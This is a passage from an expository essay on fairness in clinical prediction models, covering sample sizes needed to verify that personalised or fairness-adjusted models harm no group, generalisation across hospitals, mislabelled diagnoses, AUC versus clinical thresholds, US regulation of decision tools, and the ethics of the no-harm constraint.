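Ustun and colleagues also prove how much data would be enough to guarantee rationality and envy-freeness from the training results alone. Let $\hat{\varepsilon}_a$ be the smallest advantage in training accuracy that group $a$'s model has over the pooled model and over any other group's model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both guarantees hold for new cases if $\hat{\varepsilon}_a$ is positive and every group has

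$$n_a \ge \frac{64 \ln|\mathcal{H}| + 4 \ln\!\big(2K^2/\delta\big)}{\hat{\varepsilon}_a^{\,2}}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models and $K$ is the number of groups. With 1,000 candidates, four groups, 95% confidence and an observed advantage of 5 points, the numerator is 442 + 26 = 468. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 187,000 people per group. Changing one number at a time shows what drives the requirement:

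| Candidate models | Groups | Observed advantage | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 points | 187,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 5 points | 191,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 5 points | 364,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 point | 4.7 million |

Adding groups barely changes how much data each group needs, but it raises the total in proportion. The size of the advantage matters most. None of the paper's datasets is nearly large enough, since the largest, on lung cancer, has 62,916 people across all groups. The formula covers only a finite list of models. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, Ustun and colleagues note that the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is, can replace the number of models.

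The theorem gives a sufficient number of people, but a developer may need far fewer. Most of the 187,000 comes from the term $64 \ln|\mathcal{H}|$, which is needed because the developer uses the same data to choose the models and to judge them. The number is also large because the guarantee has to hold for any population, including one in which the models disagree about nearly everyone.

Using separate test data avoids the first problem, and counting actual disagreements avoids the second. Suppose a group's new model disagrees with the pooled model on 30 of 300 test patients and is right about 23 of them. Its observed advantage is 5.3 points, with an exact p-value of 0.0026. If each of four groups compares its model with the pooled model and the other three groups' models, there are 16 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction then lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0031, so this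 comparison passes with 300 patients.

### Limits that no test can avoid

A lower bound on the data required comes from Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*. They compare a personalised model $h_p$, which uses group attributes such as sex or HIV status, with a generic model $h_0$ that does not. The benefit of personalisation is the smallest gain that any group receives:

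$$\gamma = \min_a \big[ R_a(h_0) - R_a(h_p) \big]$$

A negative value means that at least one group is worse off. In one example, a logistic regression on the Adult census data used sex, race and immigration status, which define eight groups. Using these attributes lowered the overall error rate on data held back from training from 19.5% to 19.3%, but the error rate rose in six of the groups. The largest increase was from 21.6% to 24.4%, in a group of 667 non-white men.

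The null hypothesis is that some group is harmed ($\gamma < 0$), and the alternative is that every group gains at least $\varepsilon$. A test's unreliability is the average of its probabilities of making the two possible mistakes, so a coin toss scores 50%. The question is how well the best possible test performs in the most difficult population.

In their best-known result, they consider a dataset with one record for each of 8 billion people. They conclude that no test can reliably verify a gain of one percentage point for every group if the model uses 19 or more yes-or-no attributes. With 50,000 records, the limit is three attributes. However, the error probability they report for 19 attributes, at least 97%, is a mistake, because by their own definition a coin toss never has an error probability above 50%.

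Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a tighter bound that cannot exceed 50%. For $K$ groups of $m$ people each, the error probability of any test of classification accuracy is, in the worst case, at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{K}}\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon^2)^m - 1}\right)$$

By this formula, the limit for the world's population is lower still. The bound is about 6% for 16 attributes and 49% for 17. Seventeen attributes define 131,072 groups of about 61,000 people each. If the two models were equally accurate in every group but disagreed about everyone, chance alone would make nearly 900 groups look at least one point worse off, so a single group with a real one-point loss would be hard to find among them.

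Solving the formula for $m$ gives the smallest group size at which an error probability of $v$ is not already impossible:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + 4K(1-2v)^2\big)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon^2)}$$

For a gain of 5 points and an error probability of 25%, the minimum sizes are:

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | Minimum per group | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 440 | 880 |
| 2 | 4 | 645 | 2,580 |
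| 4 | 16 | 1,135 | 18,160 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,672 | 107,008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,777 | 2.8 million |

The number of people needed per group grows slowly, but each new attribute doubles the number of groups. Real groups also differ in size, so the total would usually have to be larger for the smallest groups to reach the minimum. The 2022 paper offers a rule of thumb that each group should contain more people than there are groups. This rule is not very useful when there are few groups, because the required number then depends mainly on the size of the gain.

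For four groups and a 5-point gain, fewer than 645 people per group is too few in the worst case, while 187,000 is enough for the guarantee of Ustun and colleagues. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the lower one applies to finished models tested on new data and allows much more error.

The worst case behind the lower figure is also extreme, because it assumes that the two models disagree about every person. If they disagree on 10% of people, the same derivation replaces $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon^2/0.1$, and the minimum falls from 645 to about 65. The limits are therefore a reason for caution about using many attributes at once, but they do not show that a developer with two similar models and four groups cannot test for harm.

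### An inconclusive result from intensive care

Cornelis and colleagues apply their bound to MIMIC-III, a collection of critical-care records. They trained a network to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days, with and without age and race as inputs. The changes in accuracy on the test data were:

| Group | Patients | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.6 points |
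| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.4 points |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 points |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.2 points |

Overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Cornelis and colleagues chose 0.2 points as the smallest effect worth detecting, and for effects of that size the bound exceeds 40%. They conclude that the data cannot show whether personalisation helps or harms, and that a hospital would probably keep the generic model.

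The loss among younger non-white patients is about ten times the chosen threshold. Whether it is statistically significant depends on how often the two models disagree, which the paper's results do not include. If they disagree on 10% of those patients, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the one-sided p-value is 0.04, or 0.14 after correcting for testing four groups. A hospital could then not be confident that the loss is real, and would also have no grounds to call the model harmless.

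When the network predicted the length of stay as a number, the bound fell below 5%. Cornelis and colleagues then concluded that every group's predictions had improved, because the smallest gain (a reduction of 0.0021 in squared error) was above their threshold of 0.002. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a low bound means only that a reliable test might exist, and checking whether an estimate exceeds a threshold does not by itself limit false positives.

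Relaxing the criterion can reduce the data needed. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies how far each group's results are from the average across groups. Testing whether the largest of these differences exceeds a limit takes a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups. The paper replaces the largest difference with conditional value-at-risk, roughly an average over the worst-affected share of groups. The required sample then grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 multiplies it by at most 10 instead of 100. However, averaging can hide serious harm to one group, which the no-harm constraint is meant to prevent. The measure also compares each group's results with an average rather than with that group's own results under ERM.

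### Testing whether an existing algorithm can be improved

The methods above test one particular model. The null hypothesis of Auerbach and colleagues is that an organisation's existing algorithm is not improvable, meaning that no permissible alternative is fairer and also more accurate for both groups by the chosen percentages. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training half and a test half.
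2. Use the training half to find a promising alternative, by any method.
3. On the test half, test separately whether the alternative is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and fairer. The p-values come from the bootstrap, and the largest of the three is the result for this split.
4. Repeat the first three steps with new random splits.
5. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the median p-value is below 2.5%.

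All three conditions have to pass, so no Bonferroni correction is necessary, as in non-inferiority testing. A negative percentage for accuracy turns the procedure into a non-inferiority test. At −2%, for example, it tests whether the gap can narrow without either group losing more than 2% of its accuracy.

The stricter 2.5% threshold compensates for using the median p-value across splits. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 2.5%, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits give one. The median is below 2.5% only when at least half of the splits give such a p-value, which can happen at most 5% of the time. This bound holds even though the splits overlap.

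Repeated splitting also makes cheating harder. An analyst who wants to discredit an algorithm could keep drawing new splits and report only the one with the lowest p-value. With ten independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 40%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median p-value over enough splits is more robust to this manipulation. If the p-values were independent, seven splits would be enough at the 5% level.

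The test is provably valid in large samples under some technical conditions, no matter how the analyst searches for an alternative. A poor search cannot raise the false-positive rate above its limit, but it can miss an improvement. Even with unlimited data, the test is certain to find an existing improvement only if the search method settles on one as the data grow.

Their hospital data covered 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as white and 5,582 as Black. The hospital's algorithm gave each patient a risk score and automatically enrolled the top 3% in the care-management programme. Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had the following year, on the view that the programme should go to the sickest. As an alternative, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict that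 number. Averaged over seven splits, the results were:

| Enrolled patients | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses, Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Illnesses, white patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients were sicker than enrolled white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The alternative selected sicker patients in both groups and nearly closed the gap between them. The median p-value was 0.0001.

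The test also gives more cautious estimates of the possible improvement. The average gap shrank by 82%, but the test supports a reduction of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. Accuracy rose by 16% for Black patients and 43% for white patients, but the test supports a gain of up to 9% for both groups without widening the gap. When Auerbach and colleagues instead measured accuracy by the expected cost of enrolled patients' care, they could not reject the null hypothesis.

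This is strong evidence that the hospital could have chosen patients better, but it does not show that both groups would be at least as well off. Places are limited, as in the Kansas outreach programme, so any extra places for Black patients would come from white patients, and an average over enrolled patients leaves out those who lose their places.

A rejection shows only that a better algorithm exists. Auerbach and colleagues suggest that an organisation that needs a replacement should rerun the search on all its data and use the result. No unused data would then remain to test that algorithm, so a hospital that wanted to rule out harm from it would need data from new patients. If the test does not reject, there may be no improvement to find, the sample may be too small, or the search may not have been good enough to find an improvement.

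## Why the criterion is hard to meet in healthcare

Few hospitals have the thousands of test patients per group needed to rule out a one-point loss. More patients would ease that problem, but they would not correct wrong diagnoses in the records or show how a model will perform at another hospital.

### Small and unequal groups

Decoupled classifiers raised worst-group AUC on Harvard-GF but lowered it on HAM10000, and Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to group balance. The 2,100 training patients in Harvard-GF include equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. With patients grouped by race, worst-group AUC rose from 78.1% to 80.4%.

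But balance cannot be the whole explanation. HAM10000 has about 8,000 training images, with roughly 2,300 in the older group, more than three times as many as in each racial group in Harvard-GF. The collection is also fairly balanced by sex, with about 54% of the images from men. The rarity of malignant lesions may matter more. The training data contain only about 1,100 of them, split between the groups, and each group's final layer has 1,026 parameters.

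Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, fitted a separate logistic regression to each group in six clinical datasets. They used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The table compares the separate models with a generic model that ignores group membership, in percentage points of AUC.

| Dataset | Patients | Groups | Best change for a group | Worst change for a group |
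|---|---|---|---|---|
| mortality | 25,366 | 6, by age and sex | +11.4 | +1.1 |
| saps | 7,797 | 4, by age and HIV status | +1.7 | −24.6 |
| cardio_mimic | 5,289 | 4, by age and sex | +5.3 | +0.6 |
| cardio_eicu | 1,341 | 4, by age and sex | +9.6 | −10.4 |
| apnea | 1,152 | 6, by age and sex | +11.9 | −0.5 |
| heart | 181 | 4, by age and sex | +3.9 | −19.0 |

Only two of the six datasets showed gains for every group. The total number of patients does not reliably predict whether groups will gain, since the largest loss came from the second-largest dataset, probably because few of its patients had HIV. The heart result is weak evidence because the test set had only 36 patients, about nine per group.

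### Personal information that makes predictions worse

For most clinical models, developers train a single model for all groups and add age, sex or race as inputs, expecting the extra information to help everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a group should benefit from providing its data. They call a model's use of group attributes fair if it satisfies rationality and envy-freeness. The baseline is a generic model trained without those attributes.

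The usual way to add the attributes is to give each one a fixed effect on the risk score, such as one amount for being young and another for being female. This can fail when the attributes interact. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct an example in which group membership determines the outcome:

| Group | True outcome | Errors, generic model | Errors, model with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | Negative | 0 | 24 |
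| 25 young men | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The generic model predicts "negative" for everyone and makes 50 errors. Adding age and sex reduces the total to 24, but all 24 errors fall on young women. A linear model cannot avoid this if it gets the other three groups right. Let $b$ be the score of an older man, $y$ the effect of being young and $f$ the effect of being female. A positive score means a positive prediction, so the model needs $b < 0$, $b + y > 0$ and $b + f > 0$. A young woman's score is then

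$$b + y + f = (b + y) + (b + f) - b > 0$$

which gives her a positive prediction, although her true outcome is negative.

The same pattern appeared in a model that screens for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. These groups had 49 and 123 members, so the increases amount to about one and three extra errors. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the harm also appeared in the test data.

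Across the six datasets, adding the attributes in this way changed overall test error very little, from 1.3 points worse to 0.3 points better. The effect on individual groups was sometimes much larger. In the sleep apnea data, one group's error rose by 9.6 points.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found at least one statistically significant violation of fair use on four of the six datasets when they measured performance by error rate. However, their results table lists violations on five datasets, and for sleep apnea it lists six groups that gained and four that were harmed, although there were only six groups. These inconsistencies make the counts hard to interpret, so the sizes of the changes are better evidence.

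No single way of adding the attributes avoided harm in every case. In the cardio_eicu data, the usual method harmed older men. Giving every combination of age and sex its own term prevented that but harmed older women. A developer can instead return a harmed group to the generic model, much as FairSDE falls back on ERM, but only after finding out which group is harmed.

### When the model moves to another hospital

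A comparison with ERM at one hospital may not hold at the next, where patients, scanners and disease rates differ. Both models may do worse there, and what matters for the no-harm constraint is which of them deteriorates more. If $R_a$ is group $a$'s risk at the original hospital and $R'_a$ its risk at the new one, then

$$R'_a(h) - R'_a(h_{\text{erm}}) = \big[R_a(h) - R_a(h_{\text{erm}})\big] + \big[R'_a(h) - R_a(h)\big] - \big[R'_a(h_{\text{erm}}) - R_a(h_{\text{erm}})\big]$$

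Suppose ERM misses 20% of diseases in women at the original hospital and a new model misses 19%. At the second hospital, ERM misses 23% and the new model misses 25%. The new model goes from one point better than ERM for women to two points worse, because its miss rate rises by six points while ERM's rises by three.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this problem in medical imaging, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, including ERM, GroupDRO and adversarial training. They then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Their main measure of unfairness was the gap between patient groups in underdiagnosis, which is how often a network labels a sick patient healthy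 or misses a particular disease.

On new X-rays from Boston, several methods closed most of the gap with little loss of overall AUC. Networks with a higher overall AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and grouping. It was negative in five and positive but weak in three more. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

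In another test, Yang and colleagues trained an ERM network on the Californian X-rays to recognise images without disease. In California, it misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. Both sexes were worse off than in California, because the rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. A developer who had checked only the Californian data would have seen almost no gap.

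Choosing networks whose internal representations contained less information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training had the smallest average gap of the six methods. Both results fit Jones and colleagues' finding that removing group information can help when the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model is used.

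The published p-values overstate the evidence for this rule. One is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small for any rank test on the study's 42 test settings to produce. The researchers evidently applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of those settings, and more resamples would have lowered the p-value further without adding evidence. A smaller gap also does not mean that nobody is harmed. The rule allowed an overall AUC up to 5% below that of the best ERM network, and Yang and colleagues warn that equalising error rates often levels down, narrowing gaps by making some groups worse off.

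They also chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, which a hospital can do only if it has patients with known diagnoses. A hospital that kept the developer's threshold could see larger changes.

A review from October 2025, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that AI models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients they detect, stayed above 85% in most tests. Training on data from several hospitals improved the results. These figures combine all patients, so a particular group could have lost much more than the average.

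Yang and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI models on data from other sites, and they recommend that hospitals monitor each group's results for as long as a model is in use. To check the no-harm constraint, a hospital would also have to keep running the ERM model on the same patients, since its performance changes too.

### Wrong diagnoses and wrong measurements

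Every comparison so far treats the recorded diagnosis as correct. In MIMIC-CXR, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so a disease that the radiologist missed usually counts as absent. If radiologists miss a disease more often in one group, a model can learn to miss it in that group too, and will score better for doing so.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. Doctors have recorded it in 70 of those 100 and missed it in the other 30.

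| | ERM baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases detected (of 70) | 60 | 62 |
| Unrecorded cases detected (of 30) | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 900 healthy patients) | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate according to the records | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| True error rate | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The new model detects only 67 of the group's 100 sick patients, compared with 80 under the baseline. It still appears to reduce the group's errors because the baseline's 20 correct detections among the unrecorded cases count as false alarms in the records.

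Each patient with a wrong label counts in the wrong direction. If the new model switches to the wrong recorded answer for a net share $s$ of the group, then

$$\text{true change in error} = \text{measured change in error} + 2s$$

In the example, $s$ is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%, so a measured improvement of 1.7 points is really a loss of 1.3 points. In the worst case, the new model switches to the wrong answer for every mislabelled patient, so a measured gain of one point is certain to be real only if fewer than 0.5% of the group's labels are wrong.

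Random recording errors are less dangerous than errors that follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern from its training data. Random errors make a real difference between the two models look smaller but do not reverse it, as long as they are unrelated to which model is right and affect fewer than half of the patients on whom the models disagree.

Medical devices can cause similar errors. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oxygen levels from fingertip sensors with levels measured in arterial blood. When the sensor read 92% to 96%, the arterial level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A model that learned to predict low oxygen from sensor readings could look equally accurate for both groups and still miss more of the Black patients who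 need oxygen.

The choice of outcome matters too. Auerbach and colleagues, for example, got different results for illnesses and costs. A hospital can reduce these problems by having specialists re-examine a random sample of patients from each group. The sample has to include patients with no recorded disease, because any missed cases are among them.

### AUC and the clinic's threshold

Even with correct labels, a group's AUC can rise while a clinic misses more of its sick patients. In another invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease and the clinic follows up only those with a high score:

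| Score | Sick patients, old model | Sick patients, new model | Healthy patients, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 70 | 180 |
| Medium | 5 | 28 | 270 |
| Low | 15 | 2 | 450 |

A sick patient with a high score ranks above the 80% of healthy patients with lower scores and ties with the other 20%, which gives a 90% chance of ranking higher when ties count as half. The corresponding chance is 65% for a medium score and 25% for a low one. The AUC is the average over the sick patients:

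$$\text{Old: } 0.80 \times 90\% + 0.05 \times 65\% + 0.15 \times 25\% = 79.0\%$$

$$\text{New: } 0.70 \times 90\% + 0.28 \times 65\% + 0.02 \times 25\% = 81.7\%$$

The new model has a higher AUC because it moves 13 sick patients out of the lowest category. But it also moves 10 sick patients out of the highest category, which raises missed diagnoses from 20 to 30 without reducing false alarms. A developer who defines harm by AUC would accept this model, but one who counts missed diagnoses would reject it.

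The clinic could follow up medium scores as well. The new model would then detect 98 of the 100 sick patients, but false alarms would rise from 180 to 450. Whether the group benefits depends on how the clinic values the two kinds of error. A common measure, net benefit, counts the sick patients detected and subtracts the false alarms after dividing them by the number that would be as bad as one missed case. If that number is nine, the results per 1,000 patients are:

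| Model and rule | Detected | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high scores only | 80 | 180 | 60 |
| Old, high and medium scores | 85 | 450 | 35 |
| New, high scores only | 70 | 180 | 50 |
| New, high and medium scores | 98 | 450 | 48 |

The old model is better for this group even if the clinic chooses the best threshold for each model. The new model becomes better only if a missed case is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm and the clinic lowers its threshold.

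Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They predicted which of 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury would die in intensive care. For Black men, adding sex and race to the model raised AUC from 77.9% to 79.9% but also raised the error rate from 26.7% to 29.4%. The test set had only about 410 patients in all, so these estimates are imprecise.

Calibration can also get worse. A model is well calibrated for a group if, for example, about 10% of the members it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the disease. If it underestimates one group's risk, a clinic that treats everyone above 10% will miss people in that group, even if the model ranks them perfectly by risk. Among Yang and colleagues' networks for recognising X-rays without disease, those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation ranged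 from −0.45 for sex and race together to −0.85 for age.

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies and found 62 fairness metrics. Of these, 18 were developed specifically for healthcare, and only one measured clinical utility, the balance of benefit and harm from acting on a prediction. The review also criticises the heavy reliance on metrics that depend on a threshold. Such a metric is informative when it uses the threshold at which doctors act, but may give little information about patients if the researcher uses 50% by default.

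### What happens when race or sex is removed

Some developers respond to these problems by removing race or sex from a model's inputs. This can itself harm a group. The kidney-injury model shows what each group would gain or lose if a hospital switched to the generic version, which uses neither attribute:

| Group | Error with sex and race | Error without them | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
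| Black men | 29.4% | 26.7% | 2.7 points better |
| Men of other races | 25.3% | 23.4% | 1.9 points better |
| White men | 21.9% | 30.0% | 8.1 points worse |
| Black women | 55.5% | 59.0% | 3.5 points worse |
| White women | 21.9% | 23.9% | 2.0 points worse |
| Women of other races | 20.4% | 27.0% | 6.6 points worse |

Two groups would gain and four would lose, so neither version meets the no-harm constraint with the other as the baseline. The exact figures need caution because the paper's text and table give different ranges for these changes. Separate models did better than the generic one for all six groups. The largest improvement was for Black women, whose error rate fell from 59.0% to 25.9%, but this result comes from a small part of an already small test set.

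The best-known case in medicine is the formula that uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An American formula from 2009 gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared this formula with two alternatives, using direct measurements from 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

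| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula, race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Dropping only the race term almost doubled the size of the median error for Black patients. Refitting the whole formula brought the error for Black patients back to about its original size but increased the size of the median error for everyone else, so by this measure the new formula harms other patients.

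An estimate that is too high makes the kidneys look healthier than they are, which can delay treatment or a place on the transplant list. The 2021 formula makes this mistake less likely for Black patients and more likely for others. An estimate that is too low can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. Formulas that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate, and their errors differed less between the groups. As in the exam example of Dutta and colleagues, adding a measurement helped more than changing the adjustment could.

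Removing race from a model can also directly hurt a minority group. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California. When race and ethnicity were removed, the share of recurrences the model missed rose from 9.2% to 12.0% among Hispanic patients and fell from 7.9% to 3.1% among white patients, although the confidence intervals for Hispanic patients overlap widely.

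Leaving race out of the inputs may not remove it from the model. Yang and colleagues could predict patients' race, sex and age from the internal representations of networks trained only to diagnose disease. A hospital still has to record these attributes to check whether any group is worse off. If the hospital will use the information only for this check, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend telling patients so.

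### The American rule on clinical decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this explicitly to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models and simple formulas. The American College of Radiology explains that hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools they use take a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The deadline for complying was 1 May 2025.

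These duties still apply after a court challenge to other parts of the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

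It is less clear how strictly HHS will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology had already pointed to changing priorities and a reorganisation of the department. In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A policy has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more than others, intentionally or not. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, without public consultation.

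The change applies to the Title VI regulations, not to the section on decision tools. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS is now probably less likely to act against a hospital whose model unintentionally makes more errors for Black patients. The rule on decision tools sets no limit on any group's error rate and requires no comparison with a baseline, so a hospital could comply without knowing whether its model meets the no-harm constraint.

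Hospitals may also find it harder to get the information they need about predictive tools. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including details of its training data, validation and performance. A rule that HHS finalised on 26 October 2026 drops this requirement (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs (Landi, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, 2026). Hospitals still have to identify tools that use race or sex, but may now have to negotiate with developers for the details or test the tools on their own patients.

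## Should fairness gains have to leave every group no worse off?

The federal rule on decision tools does not require hospitals to meet the no-harm constraint, so the case for it has to be an ethical one. The argument behind the work of Tan and colleagues, and of Ustun and colleagues before them, has three premises:

1. Less accurate predictions harm the patients who receive them.
2. Doctors must not harm one group of patients to make it more equal with another.
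3. The right way to tell whether a fairness method harms a group is to compare it with ERM.

It follows that a fairness method must leave every group at least as well off as ERM does. Tan and colleagues argue for the first two premises but build the third into their definition of harm.

The second premise rests on the principle of non-maleficence, for which both papers cite Beauchamp and Childress's textbook on medical ethics. Ustun and colleagues limit the argument to fields that have such principles. They consider parity more suitable for hiring and sentencing, where a model that treats groups unequally may be a means of wrongful discrimination.

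### Does a less accurate model harm anyone?

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a loss of welfare. This is easy to accept in medical diagnosis, where a one-percentage-point rise in the error rate among 10,000 patients means 100 more people with a missed disease or a false alarm.

Whether this counts as harm or as a smaller benefit depends on what the patients had before. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 18% of group A, an ERM model would misdiagnose 10%, and a fairer model 12%. A hospital that already uses the ERM model makes group A worse off by switching to the fairer one. A hospital that has never used a model makes group A better off by introducing the fairer one, though by less than if it had introduced the ERM model. A complaint against the second hospital has to rest on the duty to benefit patients, which most people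 think is less strict than the duty not to harm them.

A critic can also say that the better-served group never had a claim to its advantage. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses advantages that people owe to luck, such as fertile land or inborn talent. He reasons that if the cause of an advantage is arbitrary, those who have it can make no principled objection to redistribution. Likewise, a group that happens to supply most of the training images did nothing to deserve a better classifier.

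Parfit adds that this only removes an obstacle to redistribution; someone who wants to redistribute still needs a reason. The critic's point therefore counts when one group's loss makes another's gain possible, but not when the loss helps nobody. Also, a missed cancer is bad for a patient whether or not she deserved better than other people or had a right to the model that would have found it.

### A baseline built on biased data

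The third premise is the weakest, because the ERM model inherits the flaws in its data. Suppose a hospital collected most of its images from group A, and its ERM model errs on 10% of A and 20% of B. If it had collected equal numbers from both groups, the error rates would have been 11% and 14%. A model with those rates fails the no-harm constraint because its error on A is higher, although it would have been the baseline if the data had been balanced.

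Labels can also reflect past discrimination. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science, where men and women had almost equal admission rates. To imitate discrimination, they relabelled 25% of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on the altered labels admitted women at 71% of the men's rate. A no-harm constraint that used this model as its baseline and counted admissions as the benefit would protect the advantage that the simulated discrimination had given men.

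A defender can reply that a developer can train and test an ERM model but can only guess what ideal data would have produced. When the constraint measures errors against correct labels, it also does not protect decisions that were already wrong. These are good reasons to use ERM as a practical reference point, but they do not make its error rates a moral standard.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises methods that minimise a measured disparity without considering its causes or the long-term effects of enforcing parity. A comparison with ERM has the same limitation. For example, a hospital cannot learn from error rates alone why it has so few images from group B.

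### A small loss for a large gain

Many people would accept a small loss for the best-served group if it brought a large gain for the worst-served. One reason is Parfit's Priority View, according to which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Their priority depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, so a benefit to them would matter just as much if nobody else were better off. Parfit compares them to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if there were nobody below them.

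Take the usual baseline, with error rates of 10% and 20%, and 10,000 people in each group:

| Model | Error, A and B | Change in A's errors | Change in B's errors | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11%, 14% | +100 | −600 | −500 |
| Model 2 | 15%, 16% | +500 | −400 | +100 |
| Model 3 | 20%, 20% | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |

All three models fail the no-harm constraint. Anyone who counts all errors equally would still prefer Model 1 to the baseline. Model 2 is acceptable only to someone who thinks preventing an error in group B matters more than 1.25 times as much as preventing one in group A. No weight on B's errors can justify Model 3, because B gains nothing.

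Under the Priority View, extra weight depends on how badly off a person is, and a person in group A with an undetected melanoma may be just as badly off as one in group B. A hospital would therefore need a further reason to give errors on group B extra weight, for example that B's members are generally sicker or poorer, or that living with a higher risk of misdiagnosis is itself a way of being badly off.

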